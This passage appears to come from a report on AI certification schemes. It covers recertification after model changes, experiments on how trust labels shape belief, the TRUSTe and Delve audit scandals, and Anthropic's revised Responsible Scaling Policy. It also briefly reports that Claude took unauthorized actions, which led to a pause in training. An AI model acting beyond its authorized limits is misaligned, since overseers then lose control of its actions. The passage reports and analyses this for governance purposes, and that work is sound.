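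Suppose Tarn replaces Larch 3 with a newer model in November. The "Underlying model" line becomes false, and the certificate ends under the terms in its last line. The results for refund decisions and personal data remain true of the old agent but are weak evidence about the new one, which may interpret shoppers' requests differently or be vulnerable to other tricks. The refund limits still hold because they depend on the payment program, not the model. The certifier could therefore issue a new certificate after confirming that the program is unchanged and repeating only the other two tests.

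Tarn might not know that the model has changed. Many companies rent models from larger developers, and a supplier can update a model without changing its name. The example therefore gives a dated release. Tarn would have to use that release and ask its supplier for notice before any change.

The certifier could also send the agent a fixed set of questions every week and look for unexpected differences in its answers. Brundage and colleagues say that such methods may reveal significant changes to a model. They add that researchers do not yet understand the methods' limits and have done little work on detecting changes to instructions or filters.

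Smaller changes are harder to handle. Tarn may rewrite the agent's instructions every week, and certifying each version would be too expensive, yet one careless sentence could make the agent more willing to reveal an address. Brundage and colleagues note that there is no agreed threshold for how large a change should trigger recertification. Until there is one, the scheme could require Tarn to file every change with the certifier, which would decide whether to repeat any tests and record its decision in the public register.

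## Checking what readers infer from a label

Few shoppers will read the one-page certificate for Tarn's customer-service agent. They are more likely to see a small badge beside the chat window and decide from that whether to type in their address. The certificate supports fairly narrow beliefs, such as that the agent revealed no addresses in 600 attacks. A scheme owner needs to know whether the badge changes what people believe, and whether they then believe more than the certifier found.

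Several experiments have tested whether AI labels raise trust. Researchers have paid much less attention to whether people understand what a label certifies.

### Experiments in which labels raised trust

For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others, who matched the Swiss population in age and gender. They used the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss label with 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and "fair user interaction". Survey participants chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music recommendations, route planning or price comparison). They rated their trust in each system from 0 to 100, read about the label, and then rated both again as if the systems had earned the label.

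Average trust rose by 9.1 points for the high-stakes systems, from 49.4 to 58.5, and by 6.6 points for the low-stakes ones, from 66.7 to 73.3. Willingness to use the systems rose by 8.4 points for the high-stakes systems and 4.6 for the low-stakes ones. Scharowski and colleagues conclude that labels have more effect when the stakes are high. But the low-stakes systems started with higher ratings and had less room to improve. The two increases in trust were almost equal relative to how much people's individual changes varied, at about half a standard deviation each.

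The survey had no control group that rated the systems twice without hearing about the label, so some people may have raised their second rating because they guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The foundation that owns the label paid 2,500 Swiss francs towards the survey sample, although the researchers say they designed and analysed the study independently.

*Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) compared separate groups, which avoided the problem of repeated ratings. In the first experiment, 128 people recruited through social media and direct messages imagined applying for a job at a company that used a fictional AI system, MyJob, to decide whom to interview. People who saw an invented label for trustworthy AI rated MyJob's competence and reliability 0.95 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who saw no label. The second experiment, with 232 people,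 added a version of the label that listed seven principles from a European Union expert group. The plain label raised the rating by 2.06 points and the detailed one by 2.63.

The third experiment tested 846 people whose age, gender and ethnicity roughly matched the British population. The detailed label raised ratings of competence and reliability by about 0.8 points, less than a third of its effect in the second experiment. People's intention to use the system averaged 3.40 without the label and 4.04 with it. The midpoint of the scale is 4, so the label moved the average response from mild reluctance to indifference. The effect was about the same for high-stakes systems as for systems that recommend music or television series.

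In these experiments, people who saw the label also read that experts had verified the system against set criteria, so the label was not tested alone. Many shoppers would skip that explanation. De Almeida and colleagues did not check whether participants had noticed or understood the label.

Labels can also harm products that don't carry them. In the third experiment, all participants rated a second system described as uncertified. Those who had just seen a label on another system rated the second system's competence at 3.92, compared with 4.21 among those who had seen no label. Their intention to use it was lower by a similar amount. Lower ratings would be sensible if the system had failed an assessment, but its developer may have been unable to afford one. The effect may be weaker in practice, because companies don't usually announce that their product is uncertified.

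People tend to express more enthusiasm for labels than these effects would suggest. In the Swiss survey, 81% of participants said they would prefer an AI system with a label, yet their willingness to use the low-stakes systems rose by less than five points out of 100. A preference shared by almost everyone can still be weak, and survey respondents pay nothing to state one. Surveys that certifiers commission or cite, as BSI does, need particular caution because certifiers profit if people believe there is demand for their labels. Such surveys can show what respondents say they want, but not what they would pay for or whether they understand the labels.

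### Labels that made no difference

*In seal we trust* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered online experiment in which seals on AI systems generally had no effect on trust, except among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants most wanted seals that verified the AI system, but they also understood those seals least.

OwnYourAI, an AI consultancy, summarises another null result, from an experiment called *Explained or Certified?* with 436 participants. Those who saw a newly introduced seal on a system that recommended breakfasts rated their understanding of the system at 3.34 on average, against 3.35 without the seal. According to the summary, this may be because the seal was too new to have any credibility and little depended on the choice of breakfast. The low stakes alone are a weak explanation, since de Almeida and colleagues'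 label worked for music recommendations. However, de Almeida and colleagues had told participants that a specialist foundation awarded the label after an expert review.

Differences in who issues the label probably explain some of the disagreement between studies. When Scharowski and colleagues asked who should award an AI label, 49% of participants named the government, 37% a non-governmental organisation and only 5% a company. AIUC is a company, so an experiment with an imaginary non-profit foundation as the issuer may overestimate the effect of AIUC's label. A scheme owner should test its label with the real issuer's name on it.

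### Whether trust follows what was certified

Graded labels provide some of the best evidence that people respond to a label's content. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people advertisements for imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants. Some products carried a traffic-light label for low, medium or high trustworthiness, modelled on a European nutrition label, and others had none. People's trust in a product, their intention to use it and the price they thought it was worth all rose with the grade. Their opinion of the brand did not, so a higher grade didn't improve their view of everything connected with the product.

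People rated the unlabelled products about the same as those with a medium grade, much as Akerlof's buyers offered an average price for any used car. In a voluntary scheme, a maker expecting a low grade would therefore do better to leave the label off. Low grades would become rare, and buyers would keep overrating unlabelled products. A pass/fail label has a similar problem, because buyers cannot tell a product that failed from one that nobody has examined.

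Pfeuffer's participants could see which colour was better, but the experiment did not test whether they knew what the grade covered. Scharowski and colleagues came closer in their Swiss interviews, asking whether the definition of each criterion matched what the interviewee had expected. It did for 11 of the 12 people on security, nine on data protection and eight on reliability, but for only two on "fair user interaction". The label's owner uses that phrase to mean equal treatment of users, including a ban on using their data to charge them different prices. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common the misunderstanding is in the population, but ten mismatches are enough reason to change the wording.

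Some interviewees also pointed out that the label did not cover accuracy and warned that it could lead to "blind trust". One of its reliability criteria, for example, is about keeping a service running rather than giving correct answers. One survey question, about how much people trusted an AI system to diagnose illness, did not separate trust in the system's handling of data from trust in its diagnosis. Some of the nine-point increase may therefore be confidence in medical accuracy, which the label did not support.

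De Almeida and colleagues' results support this worry more directly. They also measured "affective trust", using statements such as "MyJob cares about my well-being", which an audit of recruitment software could hardly establish. In the British sample, the average score for these statements was 4.69 with the label and 3.75 without it, a bigger difference than for competence.

Even if people understand a label's scope, they may trust it too much or too little. In the earlier example of certifier shopping, a reader who saw a certificate should have been 82% sure the product was safe if applicants could try only one certifier, but 60% sure if applicants could try five. Researchers can measure whether an invented label raises trust, but not whether it raises trust too far, because the label has no record of false passes. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026)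 uses a stricter test, comparing the choices people make with partial information about AI systems with those of a perfectly rational buyer.

### Trust after a failure

Most of these studies introduced a label and measured its effect within a single session; the Swiss survey took about 15 minutes. No participant relied on a certified product for months and then learned that it had leaked their data, so the results cannot show how far trust would fall after such a failure or whether it would recover.

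One experiment let people see a certified system make mistakes. According to OwnYourAI's summary, *Certified But Imperfect*, 644 people used AI to identify bacterial infestations. Before they began, those with a certified system rated their trust at 3.53, against 3.19 for the others. They also reported being slightly less vigilant.

Once people had used the system, the certificate no longer directly affected their trust, which depended mainly on the system's reliability. An unreliable system disappointed people more if it was certified, and this disappointment reduced their trust. But certification also had a benefit: people followed an unreliable system's correct advice more often if it was certified. Someone who distrusts a faulty system may ignore it even when it is right. Trust scores alone would not have shown this benefit, so studies should also record whether people accept good advice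 and reject bad advice.

Shoppers who use Tarn's agent will rarely see its most serious failures themselves. If the agent gives a shopper's address to a stranger, the shopper may learn about it weeks later from a newspaper or a letter. The report may blame Tarn, the shop, the certifier or all three. The bacteria experiment doesn't show how people would react to such news, or whether they would stop believing the same label on other products.

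### A label in real use

The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), runs a set of labels for sustainable investment funds. Firms must notify the FCA to use one. According to the FCA's *Sustainability Disclosure Requirements (SDR) regime*, advisers and platforms that distribute a labelled fund must show retail investors both the label and a consumer disclosure. For an unlabelled fund, they must still provide the disclosure.

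In October 2026, Investment Week's *FCA sustainability labels improve trust in fund claims but usage remains low* reported research finding that the labels had increased intermediaries' trust in sustainability claims, but that usage was still low two years after the regime began. In an earlier report by the industry body UKSIF and the accountancy firm PwC, asset managers said that distributors had relatively little appetite for labelled funds, which may explain the low usage. This finding is somewhat more believable because it goes against UKSIF's interest in the regime's success.

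The FCA evidence is valuable because the labels are real and the intermediaries had two years to get used to them. But intermediaries choose funds for a living and can read the documents behind a label, so their trust is weak evidence of what an ordinary investor infers. Greater trust also doesn't show that the labelled funds deserve it. These labels are backed by a regulator that has a separate rule against misleading environmental claims. A private AI scheme has no such backing, and the experiments suggest that people care who issues a label.

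Given this low usage, experiments may overstate how much a label would affect sales, because researchers typically show the label to every participant. If a label raised trust by nine points among people who noticed it, but only one customer in ten did, average trust would rise by less than one point.

The FCA studied its readers before launch. Thinks Insight & Strategy's *Sustainability Disclosure Requirements (SDR) and investment labels regime* (2023) presents qualitative research the FCA commissioned, and the FCA's *Matter of fact-sheets* describes behavioural research on how to help consumers understand the disclosures. An AI scheme could do the same for its badge at modest cost.

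### A comprehension test before launch

The scheme owner should show people the badge where they would normally see it, such as beside Tarn's chat window, and ask, "What does this badge guarantee?" People should answer in their own words before they judge a list of true and false statements. Two assessors who don't know which version of the badge each person saw can compare people's own answers with the certificate and mark any claim that goes beyond it.

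| Statement | Does Tarn's certificate support it? |
|---|---|
| The payment program blocks refunds above £20 | Yes |
| A certifier tried to make the agent reveal addresses | Yes |
| The agent cannot reveal my address | No. It withstood 600 attacks, but up to 0.5% of similar attacks could still succeed |
| The agent never refuses a valid refund | No. It wrongly refused 1.2% of them |
| The certifier checked the shop's own computers | No. They were outside the scope |
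| The government approved the agent | No. The scheme is private |
| The certificate still applies if Tarn replaces the underlying model | No. It ends |

The true statements matter because a badge can also fail by leaving people uninformed. Someone who rejects every statement avoids overestimating what the badge means, but hasn't learned anything from it.

Some people will believe the agent cannot leak their address even without seeing a badge, so the test needs a control group that sees the same page without one. Suppose 46% of 400 people who see the badge believe this, compared with 30% of 400 people in the control group. The badge has then raised the share of people with this false belief by about 16 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9 to 23. With only 100 people in each group, the interval would run from about 3 to 29, which is too wide to guide a decision.

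The owner should set a limit in advance. It might refuse to launch the badge unless the upper end of the interval is below 10 points for every statement that could lead someone into serious harm. The badge in this example fails. Suppose a new version brought the figure down to 33% in another test of the same size. The increase would then be 3 points, with the upper end of the interval at about 9, and the badge would pass on that statement.

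The participants should include shoppers and the small shop owners who decide whether to buy the agent. Experts are a poor substitute for them. In a separate interview study of 15 experts and 15 lay users, summarised by OwnYourAI, the lay users took a more positive view of certification. The FCA has seen financial firms make similar mistakes with their own communications. *FCA highlights insufficient testing and follow-ups in accordance with Consumer Duty* (Tuahene, 2026) reports that some firms tested on too few kinds of customer or never checked whether their changes had worked. Others shortened the text or changed colours without making the meaning clearer.

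Changing the words on the badge is more likely to help. People have to supply their own meaning for "Trustworthy AI", whereas "Refund limits and address security tested, September 2026" names two things the certifier tested. But adding words doesn't necessarily make a badge clearer. De Almeida and colleagues raised trust by listing principles, without giving participants any test results for the system. The owner should therefore repeat the whole comprehension test on new participants after each change, and not treat a rise in trust as success.

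In the last part of the test, participants read an invented news story in which Tarn's agent has given shoppers' addresses to an attacker, and then answer the same questions again. People who saw no badge should read the story too, because a leak would damage trust in any product. If average trust fell from 70 to 45 out of 100 with the badge, and from 60 to 48 without it, the badge would have raised trust by 10 points before the news and lowered it by 3 points afterwards.

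Trust can fall steeply even when a label is good. The certifier had tested for address leaks, so a leak gives readers good reason to doubt that part of the certificate, but no new reason to doubt the £20 refund limit. Other participants could read that thieves took the addresses from the shop's own computers, which the certificate doesn't cover. If their trust in the certificate falls just as much, they probably never understood its scope.

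A third group could read about a leak from a different company's product with the same badge. Their answers would show how far one false pass might damage the other applicants, and give the scheme owner a rough idea of what it could lose in a scandal. The owner should tell everyone at the end that the stories were invented. It could also wait two weeks before asking a separate set of participants the second round of questions, to see whether the loss of trust lasts, provided they agreed to this beforehand and the story concerned a fictional product.

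If no short wording passes, the scheme can do without a badge and let applicants link to the certificate. Fewer people would notice a link, but those who followed it would see the scope and test results before deciding what to believe.

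## Finding certificates granted without real testing

A badge will mislead even buyers who understand it perfectly if the certifier hardly tests applicants. Buyers can't watch the testing, but they can calculate how lax it would have to be to make the badge worthless. They can also learn what to look for from two cases in online privacy and data security.

### When a label stops informing

Suppose 60% of AI agents on the market meet a safety standard, and the agents submitted for certification are typical of the market. If the certifier passes 95% of the agents that meet the standard and 10% of those that don't, then out of every 100 applicants it certifies 57 that meet the standard and four that don't. A buyer who picks a certified agent has a 93% chance of getting one that meets the standard.

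If the certifier passes 60% of the unsound applicants instead, it certifies 24 of them along with the same 57 sound ones, and the buyer's chance of getting a sound agent falls to 70%. The label still helps a little. But suppose unsound developers are keener to apply, a form of adverse selection, so that only 30% of applicants meet the standard. The buyer's chance then falls to 40%, and picking an agent at random from the whole market would be safer.

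| Applicants that meet the standard | Unsound applicants that pass | Certified products that meet the standard | Applicants refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 93% | 39% |
| 60% | 60% | 70% | 19% |
| 30% | 10% | 80% | 65% |
| 30% | 60% | 40% | 30% |

A strict examination can compensate for a poor group of applicants, as the third line shows. The odds that a certified product is sound equal the odds for all applicants, multiplied by the pass rate of sound products and divided by the pass rate of unsound ones. In the last line, that is 3/7 × 95/60, or about 0.68 to 1. To match the market's odds of 1.5 to 1 with those applicants, the certifier would have to pass sound products 3.5 times as often as unsound ones, which means cutting the pass rate of unsound products from 60% to about 27%.

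Outsiders rarely know these rates, but they can sometimes compare certified products with uncertified ones. If the certified products are worse, the last line applies to the label, whatever the cause.

### TRUSTe's privacy seals

*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared websites certified by TRUSTe with other popular sites. TRUSTe was then the best-known issuer of privacy seals, which sites such as eBay displayed to new customers. Edelman used TRUSTe's member list and a large internet provider's list of about half a million popular sites. His data on the sites' behavior came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited them automatically. The software entered a different email address in each site's sign-up form and counted the messages that arrived. It also downloaded the programs that sites offered, installed them on separate virtual computers,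 scanned them for spyware, and looked for scams and links to other bad sites.

SiteAdvisor's data marked 50 of the 924 TRUSTe-certified sites (5.4%) as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the 528,457 sites without the seal. A visitor who chose a site with the seal was therefore more than twice as likely to pick an untrustworthy one as a visitor who chose a site without it. The 95% confidence interval for the certified sites runs from about 4% to 7%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

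Edelman repeated the analysis using only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms, in case certified sites simply did more things that could go wrong. The estimated effect of certification roughly halved but remained negative and statistically significant. It also held when he controlled for a site's popularity and whether its address ended in .com or .org.

The study's weakest point is its measure of trustworthiness. TRUSTe's criteria concerned privacy and did not limit how many emails a site could send or what its software did, so a site could flood its users with email and still deserve its seal. One certified site, Maxmoolah.com, shared its users' addresses, and a single registration led to 485 emails a week. Many of Edelman's 50 sites may have met criteria that had little to do with what users cared about. He argues that users took the seal as a general sign of good conduct, which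 seems likely, but he didn't measure this. He also disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

The paper also reports that TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments and charged them up to $7,999 a year. It had revoked two certifications in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. In 2004 it investigated Gratis Internet and found nothing wrong, but New York's attorney general later found that the company had sold the details of 7.2 million users despite promising not to. In its own terms, TRUSTe told users not to rely on its certifications.

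TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings of an early version of the study and called its own process rigorous. It said that on average 12% of applicants failed to earn certification, and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website first.

Edelman suggests that a worthless seal can last if users are slow to see through it, because they keep trusting it after its first members proved trustworthy. In January 1998 TRUSTe had 28 certified sites, none of them untrustworthy according to SiteAdvisor's data. By January 2006 it had 1,554, of which 3.4% were untrustworthy. This is lower than 5.4% because it includes members outside the list of popular sites. Edelman had no data on how sites behaved in 1998, so he assumed that they had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor visited them.

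A stricter rival, BBBOnLine, required applicants to join a local business bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only three of its 287 sites in the study were untrustworthy. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because a group of sites no better than average would do at least as well about 7% of the time. BBBOnLine was slow, with a backlog of applicants, and had issued only 631 certificates when Edelman wrote. It later closed the programme to new applicants. The laxer scheme outlasted it, which is worrying for anyone who expects buyers to reward careful testing.

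The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) endorsed private privacy seals in 1999 as an alternative to comprehensive regulation. In November 2014, it took action against TRUSTe. According to the FTC (2015), TRUSTe had promised to recertify members every year but failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. If it had about 1,554 members throughout, it would have missed roughly one recertification in 11. The complaint also accused TRUSTe of misrepresenting itself as a non-profit organisation. The company agreed to give up $200,000 in profits, according to The New York Times' *FTC Penalizes TRUSTe* (2014). The final order forbids it from misrepresenting its certification process or its corporate status.

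Because TRUSTe settled, no court ruled on the complaint. The missed checks also don't prove that the sites had broken the rules. But in those cases, visitors who saw the seal had reason to believe, wrongly, that TRUSTe had checked the site within the past year.

### What TrustArc certifies now

TRUSTe became TrustArc, which still awards the TRUSTe seal and now offers it for AI as well. TrustArc's *Responsible AI Certification* assesses applicants under seven headings:

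- valid and reliable
- explainable and interpretable
- accountable and transparent
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with the risk of harmful bias managed
- safe
- secure and resilient

TrustArc's criteria draw on the EU's AI Act, the US AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the OECD's principles for AI. Its staff guide the applicant through an assessment, report any gaps and suggest fixes. A successful applicant receives the seal and a letter of attestation. TrustArc reviews the certification every year and also offers to mediate privacy disputes.

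These criteria are much broader than TRUSTe's first ones, which by one account required only that a site have a privacy policy. The FTC case does not show that TrustArc grants AI certificates carelessly, since it concerned a different programme and the missed checks ended in 2013. But TrustArc does not list a test of the AI model among its steps, so a buyer should read the seal as a claim about procedures unless the letter of attestation describes such a test. Like AIUC, TrustArc also helps applicants close the gaps it then judges. Given the company's history, a buyer might reasonably ask for the date and findings of the latest annual review.

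### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026 an anonymous author accused Delve, an American start-up, of selling "fake compliance". Delve makes software that helps companies prepare for security and privacy audits such as SOC 2. For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm is supposed to test a company's controls and write its own opinion. In a Type II report, the fuller kind, the auditor says whether the controls worked over a set period.

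In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) writes as an employee of a Delve customer who compared experiences with people at other customers. Delve allegedly supplied minutes of board meetings that had never taken place and ten prewritten risks for the risk assessment. The employee's company could publish a web page describing its security before it had done any of the work, and more than half of the measures on the page were never put in place. When the company worried that it would fail its audit, Delve replied that it had never failed one. The most serious allegation is that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions in advance, and that the audit firms only signed them.

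The evidence includes a leaked spreadsheet of audit reports. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), by the cybersecurity research firm IANS, describes allegations that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports shared nearly identical standard language, including the same grammatical errors, and that all 259 Type II reports contained the same conclusions word for word, including a sentence with a missing word.

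DeepDelver also admits that the employee's own company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because it had no time to correct them. If that is typical, it shows how adverse selection can begin. An easy process suits companies that want the report without doing the work, and few of them will complain that it was easy.

Delve denies the allegations. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* says that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the reports, and that customers can choose their own auditor. It also says that similar wording is normal because companies follow the same frameworks, and that its pre-filled documents are templates for customers to edit. This is a fair answer to part of the evidence. Accountants do use standard wording, and one faulty template could put the same missing word into hundreds of honest reports. But standard wording wouldn't explain conclusions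 written before the tests, if there were any. By Delve's own account, customers edit a draft report before the auditors test the controls. That is harmless if the draft only describes the company's systems, but not if it already contains the auditor's findings.

In a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, conceded that the company had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standard. He said it was removing some audit firms from its network, offering customers free new audits and halting all automation that touched the auditors' work. He also said that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences and stolen internal data, including the audit spreadsheet, to run a smear campaign. He thus in effect confirmed that the spreadsheet came from Delve, but disputed the conclusions the anonymous posts drew from it.

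Others have confirmed some of the consequences but not the central allegation. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, had removed the company from its programme, which a co-founder described as "parting ways". Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reported that several customers, including the AI companies Lovable and Wispr Flow, had announced moves to rival platforms. The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, said it was looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor it did not name, and promised action against any members who had broken professional standards. In May, Fortune's *Greenboard raises $15.5 million Series A to keep compliance from slowing down* (2026) still described the matter as allegations. No court or disciplinary body appears to have published a finding that the reports were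 fraudulent.

### Why a security scandal matters for AI certificates

The Delve reports concerned security and privacy. Even an honest SOC 2 report would not show that an AI agent gives safe answers. But an auditor of an AI management system relies on similar evidence, such as policies, risk assessments and records of meetings. If a software company can supply these ready-made for a security audit, it can supply them for an ISO/IEC 42001 audit. An auditor who doesn't interview staff or look at their daily work may not notice that the documents were ready-made.

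AI companies also depend on one another's certificates. Tarn might rent its model from one supplier and store shoppers' conversations with another. If Tarn's certifier accepts a supplier's SOC 2 report without question, a worthless report becomes part of the evidence for Tarn's own certificate.

An attack in March 2026 shows how far such dependence can extend. OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026) describes how attackers compromised LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects software to AI models, and through it reached Mercor, a company that recruits workers to train AI. The attack affected thousands of firms, and Meta stopped working with Mercor. A Business Insider article reposted by ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle says that one lawsuit over the breach names Delve as a defendant alongside Mercor and Berrie AI, the company behind LiteLLM,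 and that Delve had previously certified Berrie's compliance with certain industry standards. The lawsuit is only an accusation, and attackers also break into companies that were audited thoroughly.

A certifier could invent test results as easily as a company could invent the minutes of a board meeting. Invented test results are easier to detect, though, because a second certifier can repeat the tests on a preserved copy of the agent, while a board meeting can't be repeated.

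### What a buyer can check

A shop considering Tarn's agent can look for several warning signs before it signs a contract. Most also have innocent explanations, so the shop should treat them as reasons to ask more questions.

A search for certificates granted without real testing can start with the certifier's refusal rate. If a certifier has never failed anyone, either its applicants are unusually good or its testing is lax. Delve allegedly boasted that none of its customers had ever failed an audit. But a higher refusal rate doesn't prove that testing is stricter. In the earlier table, the worst label has a refusal rate of 30% and a better one has only 19%, because the worst label attracts more unsound applicants.

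TRUSTe's 12% refusal rate is just as ambiguous. If it passed 95% of sound applicants, it caught three-quarters of the unsound ones if 90% of all applicants were sound, but fewer than a quarter if only 60% were. The shop should therefore also ask how many applicants passed at the first attempt, how many withdrew and what the others had to repair. Certifiers that help applicants fix faults before the final test may refuse very few without being lax. The applicant's record of failures matters too, because the applicant may have tried several certifiers until one passed it.

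The shop can easily spot identical wording if it can obtain two or three reports by the same certifier on different companies. The standard paragraphs should match, but the system description, risks, number of items tested and results should differ. The AICPA has told its peer reviewers, accountants who inspect other firms' audits, to watch for the same problem. As Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains, an auditor who ignores a client's particular risks may produce identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and testing procedures. If a report on Tarn's refund agent listed the same ten risks as a report on a medical chatbot, the auditor probably hadn't considered the particular risks of either system.

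The shop should also compare the time from application to certificate with the work that the certificate describes. A report on how controls worked over six months can't be finished in three weeks, unless the company was already collecting the evidence. In the one-page certificate imagined earlier for Tarn, two people judged each of 2,000 refund requests. At three minutes per judgement, that would take 200 hours, which is five weeks for one person or one week for five. Fast preparation is less suspicious, because software can collect logs and settings in minutes. The shop should check that the auditor wrote the conclusions after the last test.

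Then the shop can look up the firm that signed the report. A SOC 2 auditor in the United States should hold a state accounting licence and take part in peer review. But Lema's *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms* notes that a firm's first review is ordinarily not due until 18 months after it enrols, so a new firm can be properly enrolled in peer review before anyone has inspected its work. The shop should ask for the result of the latest review. For an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, it should check the certifier's accreditation instead.

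IANS also advises buyers to ask whether the auditor has a business relationship with the company's compliance software supplier, and how many clients it audits a year. Buyers can use the number of clients to estimate how much time each audit gets. If a firm with five auditors signs 250 reports in six months, each report gets about two and a half working days of one person's time. That may be enough to read a folder of documents but not to test an agent.

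The last thing to look for in the report is exceptions, such as controls that failed, tests the auditor couldn't finish and incidents during the period. Buyers often prefer a clean report, but in real companies staff forget to close old accounts and systems break. One clean report isn't enough to tell whether the testing was real, but a long run of them from the same auditor is more suspicious. Lawyers writing on Mondaq say that "zero incidents" across dozens or hundreds of organisations should invite scrutiny. If only one company in 20 had an incident worth reporting, the chance that 100 honest reports would contain none is about 0.6%.

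These signs should change the shop's opinion by different amounts. Suppose that one certifier in ten barely tests anything, and that copied risk assessments appear in the reports of 80% of those careless certifiers but only 5% of the careful ones. A shop that finds copied risk assessments should raise its estimate of the probability that the certifier is careless from 10% to 64%. A second sign, such as reports finished too quickly, would raise the estimate further, but usually by less than it would on its own, because certifiers that copy their reports also tend to finish them quickly.

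If the shop still has doubts, it can ask Tarn for the evidence behind a few claims chosen at random. If half the controls that Tarn lists don't exist, as DeepDelver alleges happened on Delve's security pages, a check of five will find at least one missing 97% of the time. If only one in ten is missing, a check of five will find a missing control 41% of the time, and a check of ten 65% of the time. The shop can also test some claims itself. For example, it could set up a trial version of the agent, ask for a £25 refund and see whether the payment program blocks it.

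## Keeping a label accurate as standards and products change

A certificate can mislead buyers six months after it is granted, even if the certifier was honest and tested the agent thoroughly. By then, the criteria may have become easier to meet, or so many other labels may have appeared that buyers can't tell which are strict. The scheme owner may have reinterpreted its own rules, or the agent may have harmed someone. An expiry date offers little protection, because any of this can happen before then.

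### Criteria that become easier to meet

Suppose Tarn's certificate certifies that it follows its own refund policy, which allows its agent to wrongly refuse at most 1% of valid requests. An auditor confirms this. Tarn then finds the limit too expensive to meet and raises it to 3%. When the auditor returns, Tarn is following the new policy, so the auditor renews the certificate in the same words. Both certificates are true, but the policy now allows three times as many wrongful refusals.

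Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, shows how this could happen at a leading developer. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. If Anthropic could not secure a model well enough, even with interim measures, it would delete the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and pause the training of any model at least as capable until the required security was in place.

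Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits Anthropic to delaying a highly capable model if the company is clearly ahead of its competitors, or if it has strong evidence that they all have strong safety measures that it has yet to match.

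Under version 2.2, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a written case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but added that it was increasingly difficult to be confident of this. Two weeks later the rewrite replaced the threshold with a much higher one. In the July version, a model reaches it only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automated research. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic no longer commits to making the written case, although its new risk reports may include some of the same analysis.

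In both versions, Anthropic promises that an outside party will check about once a year whether it has kept the policy's main procedural commitments. Both limit this review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore find that Anthropic had complied with each version, even though Anthropic promises less in the later one. Although the review doesn't lead to a certificate, a scheme that certified developers against their own safety policies would have the same weakness.

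Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains the company's reasons. If one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The thresholds had also proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of its quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. The federal government had made little progress on safety rules, and some of the strongest security measures might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic says it could have defined the future safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent. Outsiders would also have found that kind of weakening much harder to notice.

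Critics saw the change as a broken promise. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks it better to announce such a change than to break a commitment quietly, but argues that people had relied on this one. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replies in his own post that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but he accepts that it was easy to think the promise was binding. Version 2.2 did allow Anthropic, in a footnote, to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, but few people who see a label will read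 the footnotes.

Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They point out that Anthropic has not lowered any existing protection and that the new risk reports also cover some models it uses only internally. They would rather have an honest policy than commitments a company won't keep. But they worry that some of the 11 other companies with similar frameworks will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

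A company may also act just as carefully after weakening a promise. Anthropic can still pause whenever it thinks fit, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had paused some training environments while it added real-time monitoring and strengthened the barriers around its models. A certifier can report such a pause after it happens, but it can't certify that a company will do more than it has promised.

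A scheme owner can prevent most of this trouble by setting minimum criteria that no applicant's own policy may go below. A certificate that refers to a company's policy should name the version and end if the company weakens that policy. The owner can check whether the scheme's own criteria have weakened by applying the new ones to applicants it refused the year before. If 10 of 40 would now pass without having changed anything, the label has become easier to get.

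### Labels that buyers cannot rank

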